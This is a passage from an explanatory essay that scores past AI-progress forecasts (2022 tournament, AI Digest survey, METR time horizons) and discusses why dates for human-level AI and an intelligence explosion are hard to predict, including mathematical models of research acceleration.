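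Ray Kurzweil's most important prediction, human-level AI by 2029, sounded extreme in 1999. Some professional forecasters now expect superhuman AI even sooner than that. His prediction could still turn out to be right even if he was wrong about most of the gadgets of 2019.

### Forecasts that came too late

Shannon warned in 1963 that predictions about technology are often too conservative, because people extend the past in a straight line while science tends to grow exponentially. Sixty years later, many forecasts of AI proved too conservative.

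The clearest evidence comes from the 2022 tournament on threats to humanity. By the summer of 2025, 38 of its 172 questions had answers, and Forecasting Research Institute's *What did forecasters get right and wrong* scores them. Four questions were about AI performance. Three used standard tests: competition mathematics (MATH), multiple-choice questions in many subjects (MMLU), and questions about long texts (QuALITY). The fourth was about when AI would reach gold-medal standard at the International Mathematical Olympiad, a contest for the world's best school pupils. AI did this in July 2025, years before most participants expected.

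| What happened | Probability from superforecasters | From domain experts |
|---|---|---|
| Score reached on MATH | 9.3% | 21.4% |
| Score reached on MMLU | 7.2% | 25% |
| Score reached on QuALITY | 20.1% | 43.5% |
| Olympiad gold by July 2025 | 2.3% | 8.6% |

These are bad misses, especially for the superforecasters, whose average was under 10 per cent. But the four misses are related, because better language models raised all the scores. Anyone who underestimated language models was likely to get every question wrong.

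The same participants were too optimistic about climate technology, so they weren't cautious about technology in general. Superforecasters expected hydrogen made with renewable electricity to cost $4.50 a kilogram in 2024 and experts expected $3.50, but it cost $7.50. Machines that remove carbon dioxide from the air captured 0.01 million tonnes that year, while superforecasters had expected 0.32 million and experts 0.60 million.

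Across all 38 questions, superforecasters and experts were about equally accurate, and both did far better than educated members of the public. Yet individual forecasters failed to beat two simple rules, assuming that nothing would change or extending the current trend. One reason is that many questions were about rare events that didn't happen or quantities that change slowly. Taking the median of everyone's forecasts improved accuracy a good deal, but the median still did no better than extending the trend.

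People who followed AI more closely made better forecasts for 2025. Epoch AI helped score the predictions that 421 people made around the end of 2024 in a survey by the AI Digest. The survey's median date for HLMI was 2030, and most respondents had some experience in AI.

| Measure | When forecast | Median forecast for end of 2025 | Result |
|---|---|---|---|
| Open-ended machine-learning research (RE-Bench) | 0.60 | 1.1 | 1.13 |
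| Real software problems (SWE-Bench Verified) | 55% | 88% | 81% |
| Cybersecurity contests (Cybench) | 35% | 62% | 82% |
| Simple computer tasks (OSWorld) | 24.5% | 60% | 73% |
| Very hard mathematics (FrontierMath) | 2% | 40% | 41% |
| Yearly revenue rate of OpenAI, Anthropic and xAI | $4.7 billion | $16 billion | $30.4 billion |
| Americans who call technology the country's main problem | About 0.4% | 2% | 0.6% |

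The median forecast was almost exactly right for two of the five benchmarks, too low for two and slightly too high for one. OpenAI's o3 model, announced in December 2024, had already raised the starting scores on some benchmarks, so later entrants had an easier task. The respondents were much further off on revenue, even though they expected faster progress than almost anyone.

Respondents underestimated revenue partly because the survey gave an old figure for OpenAI. The companies' combined revenue rate was about $6.4 billion at the end of 2024. But many respondents expected revenue to keep growing two to three times a year, and even tripling the correct figure gives only $19.2 billion. Revenue actually grew almost fivefold. Respondents also overestimated public concern about technology, expecting more than three times as many Americans to name it as the country's main problem as actually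 did.

Cotra's forecast for 2026 was out of date within weeks. On 14 January she predicted that by the end of the year AI would succeed half the time at software tasks that take a person 24 hours. The best model at the time managed tasks of about five hours. Extending the trend since 2019 gave a little under 20 hours, which she raised slightly because progress might recently have sped up. In February, METR estimated that a new model could manage tasks of about twelve hours, as she describes in Planned Obsolescence's *Revisiting a prediction ten months early* (2026). Measured in doublings, the rise from five hours to twelve was more than half the progress she had expected for the whole year.

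The estimate was very uncertain, with a 95 per cent interval from 5 to 66 hours, because METR had few tasks that took so long. But the model had succeeded at least once on 14 of the 19 tasks longer than eight hours, and Cotra raised her forecast to more than 100 hours. She still gave a 10 per cent chance that AI would fully automate AI research by the end of 2026, a figure some other forecasters had thought too high.

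### Other technologies

Forecasts of other technologies give some idea of how large errors usually are. In *What Can Past Technology Forecasts Tell Us About the Future?* (2002), Richard Albright examined a hundred innovations that the futurists Herman Kahn and Anthony Wiener had called very likely by 2000. They drew up the list in 1967, the year of Minsky's prediction. A panel judged that fewer than half of the innovations had appeared by 2000, but that about 80 per cent of those in computers and communication had.

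Alexander Kott and Philip Perconti (2018) found a similar difference in forecasts of military technology made in the 1990s for about 2020. The forecasts were fairly accurate overall, and more accurate for technologies that gather and process information than for those with physical effects, such as weapons.

Nuclear fusion is the standard example of a technology that always seems a few decades away. In 1955 the physicist Homi Bhabha predicted that people would learn to release its energy in a controlled way within twenty years. In December 2022, an American laboratory for the first time got more energy out of a fusion reaction than its lasers had delivered to the fuel, though the lasers drew far more than that from the grid.

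Forecasters have tended to do well when they extended a steady trend in computing and badly when their forecasts required someone to build new physical equipment cheaply enough for wide use. The hydrogen and carbon-capture forecasts also fit this pattern, as does Kurzweil's forecast for virtual reality. This record supports near-term forecasts of AI software more than it supports a date for HLMI, which must also do physical work.

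A base rate from these studies would still be very rough. Most items on Kahn and Wiener's list were particular inventions, and a wrong prediction about one of them doesn't tell us how wrong a date for human-level AI is likely to be.

### What a short-range record can show

Good short-range forecasts show that someone understands current trends and doesn't claim to know more than they do, but so far they haven't shown whose long-range views to trust. In the 2022 tournament, the Forecasting Research Institute found almost no correlation between participants' accuracy on the 38 questions and their estimates of the risks to humanity by 2100. Epoch AI found that people who expected HLMI by 2030 had not predicted 2025 significantly better or worse than people who expected it later.

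Forecasters can agree about a trend and still disagree about how far it must go before it has a particular effect. Suppose two forecasters both expect the length of tasks that AI can do to double every 131 days, starting from twelve hours in February 2026. One thinks AI must be able to do tasks that take a human a month before it can replace programmers, and the other thinks the tasks must take a century. The first expects this in about sixteen months and the second in about five years. If each doubling took a year instead, their dates would be about ten years apart. In either case, their forecasts for the end of 2026 would be identical, so the outcome could not show which of them was right.

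The recent misses are a good reason to give more weight to fast progress over the next year or two, but they don't show how many years to subtract from a survey date such as 2047. Someone in 1957 who had watched computers improve faster than expected might have reasoned the same way and agreed with Simon.

The tournament's longer-range forecasts get their first real test in 2030, based on whether Bostrom says that AGI exists. The superforecasters' median forecast gave this a 1 per cent chance. The Samotsvety group gave 31 per cent to a differently worded event. If the answer is yes, a forecaster who gave 31 per cent on the tournament's question will have given the outcome 31 times the probability that the superforecasters did. If the answer is no, the superforecasters' advantage will be much smaller, at 99 per cent to 69 per cent. Another few years without AGI would therefore do little to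 settle who was right about the decades after 2030.

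## Why such dates are hard to predict

Slow feedback is one of several proposed reasons why predicted dates for the Singularity go wrong. The superforecasters who in 2022 gave AGI a 1 per cent chance of arriving by 2030 must wait eight years to learn how good that forecast was, and most people who date the Singularity must wait longer.

### Little feedback

Psychologists used to disagree about how good experts' judgement is. In *Competence in experts*, Shanteau (1992) traced much of the disagreement to the tasks psychologists had studied. Some had looked mainly at experts who judge human behaviour, such as clinical psychologists, and others at experts whose subject stays the same, such as physicists.

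Armstrong and Sotala list the conditions under which experts tend to do well. The problem should repeat, be fairly predictable and break down into parts, and the expert should soon find out whether each answer was right. Predicting when human-level AI will arrive meets almost none of these conditions. The only one they found it clearly met was that people expect such forecasts to contain errors. Larrick and Feiler, in *Expertise in Decision Making*, add that feedback must be accurate as well as immediate, and that experience can provide such feedback only if the task is predictable. A weather forecaster learns the outcome of hundreds of forecasts a year, while someone who predicts AGI for 2047 learns the outcome of one at most.

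Some people do forecast well on questions that are settled quickly. Drawing on the psychologist Philip Tetlock's work, Armstrong and Sotala conclude that experts who stay close to the evidence and hold their theories less rigidly deserve more trust. Most superforecasters earned that title by finishing in the top 2 per cent of a tournament run by the research arm of the American intelligence agencies. Murphy and colleagues cite a study in which their accuracy on geopolitical questions lasted for several years, so it wasn't luck. But 80,000 Hours' *Shrinking AGI timelines* warns that skill at predicting current events may not carry over to distant and radically new ones. The superforecasters' poor results on AI in the 2022 tournament support this warning.

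A lack of feedback can explain why some predicted dates were too early and others too late, because without it forecasters don't learn to correct either mistake. It doesn't explain why forecasters in one period tended to err in the same direction.

### Underestimating exponential growth

Exponential growth bias, the habit of treating exponential growth as if it were closer to a straight line, leads people to underestimate that growth. Schonger and Sele (2021), in *Intuition and exponential growth*, tested it on 227 students at Swiss universities in March 2020. They described a country with 974 cases of a disease, growing by 26 per cent a day, and asked for the number after 30 days. The correct answer is about a million, but the median guess was 15,000, and 90 per cent of the students guessed too low.

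Other students read that cases doubled every three days, which describes the same growth. Their median estimate was 256,000, and 67 per cent guessed too low. More than four-fifths of each group thought that most other participants had underestimated the number, so knowing about the bias did little to prevent it. Mathematical training does not help much either, since *Exponential Growth Bias of Infectious Diseases* notes the same mistake among people with an advanced education in mathematics.

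A straight-line estimate of exponential growth can also be too high at first. In *Correcting misperceptions of exponential coronavirus growth increases support for social distancing*, participants guessed the number of cases on each of the previous five days. Their guesses were too high for the first three days and too low for the last two. AI forecasts were also too high in the 1960s and too low in the 2020s, but Simon and Minsky were wrong because they misjudged how hard the problem was, not because they misread a growth curve.

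The bias fits the recent underestimates better. *The AI Risk Spectrum* (2025) describes two contests organised by the computer scientist Jacob Steinhardt, the first in 2021, in which skilled forecasters underestimated progress on AI benchmarks. AI experts underestimated it even more, though they came closer than the superforecasters in the 2022 tournament. The bias probably explains only part of these errors, because a test score capped at 100 per cent can't grow exponentially for long.

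People who calculate their dates, as Kurzweil did, avoid this bias but risk the opposite mistake of assuming that an exponential trend will continue. *Making AI Inevitable* (2025) criticises Altman and the AI executive Mustafa Suleyman for treating exponential growth almost as a law of technology. If the trend slows, as the fall in the price of computing did after Kurzweil's 2005 book, the predicted dates will be too early.

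The data may not show which mistake a forecaster is making. *Are AI Capabilities Increasing Exponentially?* (Ge, Bastani and Bastani, 2026) fitted an S-curve to the time horizons that METR had fitted with an exponential. On the S-curve, gains had already started to shrink. The paper was published in February 2026, the same month that METR's estimate for the best model more than doubled. Gains were evidently not shrinking yet, although that estimate had a very wide margin of error. The paper was meant to show how fragile the exponential forecast was, not to offer another forecast. It does show this, because the two curves nearly agree about the past and differ completely about 2030.

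### Dates within one's own lifetime

In 2007 Kevin Kelly, an editor of *Wired* magazine, proposed the Maes-Garreau law, which says that people predict exciting technologies will arrive around the last date at which they could still be alive to enjoy them. AI Impacts' *The Maes-Garreau Law* traces the idea to Pattie Maes, a computer scientist at MIT, who had collected public predictions of uploading, the transfer of a human mind to a computer, and compared each date with the year in which the forecaster would turn seventy. The two years matched every time, but according to Kelly, nobody kept the data.

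The law does not hold for human-level AI. If everyone predicted that AI would arrive at the end of their own life, a 30-year-old would expect it in about fifty years and a 70-year-old in about ten, so age and predicted wait would have a strong negative correlation. In AI Impacts' cleaned database of predictions, the correlation is −0.017.

*AI timeline predictions are we getting better* includes another test for wishful thinking, by Sotala, who assumed that forecasters live to 80. Of 65 predictions, 31 put AI within the forecaster's lifetime and 34 put it later. When only each person's first prediction is counted, 19 of 46 put it within the forecaster's lifetime. Wishful forecasters should have put nearly all their dates within their own lifetimes.

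AI Impacts suggests that the law could still hold for uploading or the Singularity, because these might save a person from death, while human-level AI alone would not. Single cases are weak evidence. Kurzweil, born in 1948, will be 81 in 2029, which fits the law, but 97 in 2045, which does not. Wishful thinking would make predicted dates too early, at least among older forecasters, but on present evidence it explains few of the failures.

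### Money, reputation and publicity

Founders of AI companies have a reason to give early dates, since investors fund technology that they expect soon. 80,000 Hours gives this as a reason to trust their forecasts less, and adds that few people start an AI company if they expect little progress in AI. But founders see unreleased models, and they have been among the most accurate forecasters of recent progress, though somewhat too optimistic. Their incentives may therefore have moved their dates by only a few years.

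Critics have incentives too. A scholar known for arguing that machines can't think has something to lose by predicting that they soon will, so critics should tend to give late dates or none. Many people in the early decades of computing declared AI impossible, but they don't appear on graphs of predicted dates because they gave no date. These graphs therefore make early opinion look more optimistic than it was.

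Publicity has a similar effect. Suppose ten people write books about life in 2050, and each expects AI in a different decade of the century. Those who expect it before 2050 will describe it, and the others may never mention it. AI Impacts also found a bet in the database about whether a computer would pass Turing's test by 2029. The database recorded Kurzweil's side as a prediction but left out that of his opponent, Mitchell Kapor. Even if every forecaster is unbiased, these effects make the published dates too early, though probably by less than a decade.

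### What the question asks, and whom

Some forecasts are hard to mark as early or late because the predicted event is vague. Armstrong and Sotala mention a prediction of an "Omega point" in 2040, which no one can check without first deciding what would count as one. AI could meet even a more careful definition before or after it gains the abilities people care about. The Metaculus question on AGI requires general robotic skills, so AI could do all the world's office work and still not qualify. The question doesn't require long projects or new scientific ideas, so AI could also qualify without being able to do most remote jobs, as 80,000 Hours points out. Sarma and colleagues say that clearer definitions would remove only part of the disagreement.

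Forecasts also depend on who is surveyed. AI Impacts' *Selection bias from optimistic experts* argues that people who expect AI soon are more likely to go into AI, and more likely still to work on AGI. About 80 per cent of the surveys it had recorded were of AI or AGI researchers, and around half of them were of AGI researchers in particular. AGI researchers gave dates about two decades earlier than other AI researchers, so AI Impacts concluded that the combined forecasts were probably too early by decades.

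It admitted that the AGI researchers might have known more, which now looks more likely because most forecasters have since moved towards those researchers' dates. Adding twenty years to correct for selection bias would have moved their estimates away from today's forecasts. Selection clearly changes a group's median, but it does not always make the median less accurate.

### New methods and deliberate slowdowns

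Armstrong and Sotala distinguish insight from "grind", progress that comes from a lot of ordinary work. People predict grind fairly well. The efforts of thousands of engineers averaged out into Moore's law, and even video games usually appear reasonably close to the promised date. Insight is much harder to predict. Armstrong and Sotala give the example of the Riemann hypothesis, a conjecture about prime numbers from 1859. Mathematicians seldom predict when a major problem like this will be solved, because they know how hard it is to foresee the idea it requires.

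Forecasters who say that AI will arrive once computers match the brain are assuming that only routine work remains. Moravec's forecast of 2010 failed because the hardware arrived without the ideas needed to use it. New ideas can also bring progress sooner than forecast. On ARC-AGI, a set of visual puzzles, language models' scores rose from 0 per cent in 2020 to only 5 per cent in 2024, and *The AI Risk Spectrum* notes that many people expected real progress to take years. In December 2024 OpenAI's o3, which had learned to reason at length before answering, scored about 76 per cent. Nobody could have predicted that score from the earlier trend. Of all the proposed causes of forecasting error, unforeseen methods have the best evidence, both for forecasts that were too early and for those that were too late.

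A forecast can also change what it predicts. If governments believe that AI will take over AI research next year, they may stop the largest training runs, which would make the forecast wrong. Investors who believe the same forecast may pay for more computers and bring the date forward. In a loose precedent, governments cut funding for AI in the 1970s partly because the promises of the 1960s had failed. However, a deliberate slowdown for safety didn't cause the earlier forecasts to fail, so this effect matters mainly for dates still to come.

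A forecaster would need to predict policy as well as technology, because a deliberate slowdown could delay or prevent an intelligence explosion. Li and colleagues calculate that, with the values Chan and colleagues use for the returns to research, permanently moving half of the automated workforce to other work, such as safety research, lengthens the wait for the blow-up from about 17 months to 44. Moving a share that rises with AI's ability can prevent the blow-up altogether, so that growth is only exponential. That share would have to reach 47 per cent when AI is ten times as capable as at the start, and 85 per cent when it is a thousand times as capable.

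### A date that depends on a small difference

Even a perfectly informed and honest forecaster would have trouble with the critical-mass model, because its date is unstable. In the growth equation, where p is the growth exponent, the time left before A becomes infinite is

1/((p − 1)g)

Here g is the current growth rate. Chan and colleagues start from software that doubles in four and a half months, so g is 15.4 per cent a month.

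| Growth exponent p | Time to blow-up |
|---|---|
| 1.39 | 17 months |
| 1.2 | 32 months |
| 1.1 | 65 months |
| 1.01 | 54 years |
| 1 or below | Never |

Halving the growth rate g only doubles the wait, but the effect of an error in p depends on how close p is to 1. Lowering p from 1.39 to 1.29 adds less than six months, while lowering it from 1.11 to 1.01 adds 49 years. If AI research passes the threshold gradually, p will at first be only slightly above 1, where the model's predicted date is least reliable.

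Such dates are hard to predict because they depend on the difference between two numbers of similar size. When software does all the research, p − 1 is λ − β, the benefit of extra research labour minus the rate at which ideas get harder to find. Chan and colleagues' averages are 1.40 and 1.01. If the first is a tenth lower and the second a tenth higher, the wait for the blow-up is 44 months. If the first alone is 28 per cent lower, the blow-up never comes. Published estimates differ by far more than that. The wait also begins only when AI has taken over all the research, and that date is uncertain too.

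The forecast also depends on the choice of equation. In the version that Li and colleagues studied, any fixed delay between finding an improvement and using it prevents a blow-up. With a delay of three months, the logarithm of A eventually doubles about every six months, so software that had improved a hundredfold would have improved ten-thousandfold half a year later. The lack of a singularity would hardly matter to people living through such growth, but a forecaster using this equation would have to predict that a singularity never happens.

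### When ideas arrive at random

The equation treats progress as continuous. In *The Singularity Has a Distribution*, published in October 2026, Li and colleagues model it as a series of separate ideas. Each idea takes a random time to arrive and multiplies AI's ability by a fixed factor, and the average wait for the next one gets shorter as ability rises. As in the equation, ability is certain to become infinite in finite time if r, the returns to research effort, is above 1, and otherwise it never does. But the model gives a range of possible dates instead of a single one, and the width of that range depends on how much each idea contributes.

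The table again uses Chan and colleagues' values. Its last two columns are for an observer who sees every idea, knows the starting pace, and wants to tell acceleration from steady exponential growth with at most a 5 per cent chance of error.

| Gain from each idea | Average time to blow-up | 90 per cent range | When the observer can tell | Average time then left |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1% | 16.7 months | 15.5–17.9 | After 130 ideas, or 6.6 months | 10.1 months |
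| 10% | 17.0 months | 13.4–21.0 | After 30 ideas, or 11.4 months | 5.6 months |
| Doubling | 19.0 months | 9.7–31.9 | After 9 ideas, or 17.3 months | 1.7 months |
| Tenfold | 25.2 months | 6.9–57.0 | After 5 ideas, or 24.9 months | 0.3 months |

If progress comes from many small ideas, chance differences between them average out, and most of the time before the date still remains when the acceleration becomes clear. The date is much less certain if progress depends on a few breakthroughs, and the acceleration then becomes clear only late. AI has had both kinds of progress, and Li and colleagues know of no direct way to measure the size of an idea. They present all these figures as illustrations, not as forecasts of AI.

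Real observers know much less than the one in the table. They see papers, product releases and benchmark scores rather than ideas, and they don't know the starting pace or how much each idea should increase it. METR's study of Anthropic alone took eleven weeks, longer than the time left in the third row.

As the Singularity approaches, the range of likely dates narrows in days but stays just as wide in proportion to the time left. This is because each idea speeds up everything that follows by the same factor, so what remains is always a faster copy of the whole process. When each idea doubles AI's ability, the 90 per cent range for the time left runs from 2.1 to 7.1 times the current average doubling time. That is about two to seven months if doublings come every month, and about two to seven weeks if they come every week. In both cases, the latest likely date is more than three times as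 far off as the earliest.

All this assumes that the forecaster knows p exactly. To see what happens otherwise, Li and colleagues took a 90 per cent range for r of about 0.7 to 2.1, a range that Chan and colleagues report. This gives a 26 per cent chance of no blow-up. If there is one, the median wait is 17 months, but the chance of waiting more than five years is 15 per cent and the chance of waiting more than ten is 7 per cent. Over long periods, doubling the length of the wait only halves the chance of exceeding it. The chance falls so slowly that the expected wait is infinite, even though the blow-up is certain whenever r is above 1. According to *From AGI to ASI* (2026), a mean or median date may likewise be of little use for decisions under exponential or hyperbolic growth.

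### What helps

Precise questions help people find out where they disagree. In 2025 METR and the Forecasting Research Institute asked eight AI forecasting experts and ten superforecasters how likely AI progress was to become three times as fast, meaning that effective compute would grow as much in a two-year period before 2029 as it had in the six years from 2018. The experts' median probability was 20 per cent and the superforecasters' was 8 per cent. When they assumed that AI had beaten human researchers at open-ended projects lasting a month, the medians were 20.5 and 18 per cent. Most of the disagreement about acceleration was therefore about whether AI would pass such a test.

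The same assumption about day-long tasks made little difference, because many participants already expected AI to succeed at those. The groups also stayed far apart on whether acceleration would cause extreme events in society. These results are only suggestive, because there were just eighteen participants and some seem to have understood the definition differently. They also show that precision can narrow a disagreement, which doesn't necessarily make the forecasts more accurate.

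The evidence for short-range checks is stronger, because forecasters who get quick answers can show lasting skill. Checks also expose bad models early. Under the AI Futures Project's August model, for example, the speed-up that the group estimated in November had less than a 4 per cent chance. But a model that passes these checks may still be wrong about 2045. Stating growth as a doubling time is an easy improvement, and Schonger and Sele's experiment is direct evidence that it reduces errors, at least among students thinking about a disease.

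Using several models or forecasters helps if their mistakes differ. In the 2022 tournament, taking the median forecast improved accuracy a good deal. Armstrong and Sotala suggest another test, which doesn't require waiting. They ask whether a model would still have worked if history had gone slightly differently. They think Moore's law would have survived most such changes, as long as there was a market economy and no great catastrophe. Hanson's sequence of growth modes did worse, because it conflicts with many plausible views of how the Industrial Revolution came about.

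Armstrong, Sotala and Ó hÉigeartaigh (2014) examined five well-known predictions in *The errors, insights and lessons of famous AI predictions* and recommended wider uncertainty for all kinds of AI prediction. Nobody can yet score the wide date ranges that forecasters now give, so the case for them rests mostly on the poor record of single-date predictions and on the mathematics above. A good range should also include the probability that the event never happens, which a median date usually doesn't show.

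Sarma and colleagues advise governments to prepare for several possible futures and to decide beforehand which developments would make them change their plans, such as AI automating more than half of AI research. Anthropic, using its own measure, put that share at 26 per cent for August 2026. Governments could also use Li and colleagues' model to decide when to act based on AI's doubling time instead of the date. If each idea doubles AI's ability, a government that needs twelve months to prepare and wants a 95 per cent chance of being ready has to start while doublings still take at least 5.6 months on average. In Chan and colleagues' example, the doubling time starts at 4.5 months, so by that rule the government would have to start preparing before the example begins.
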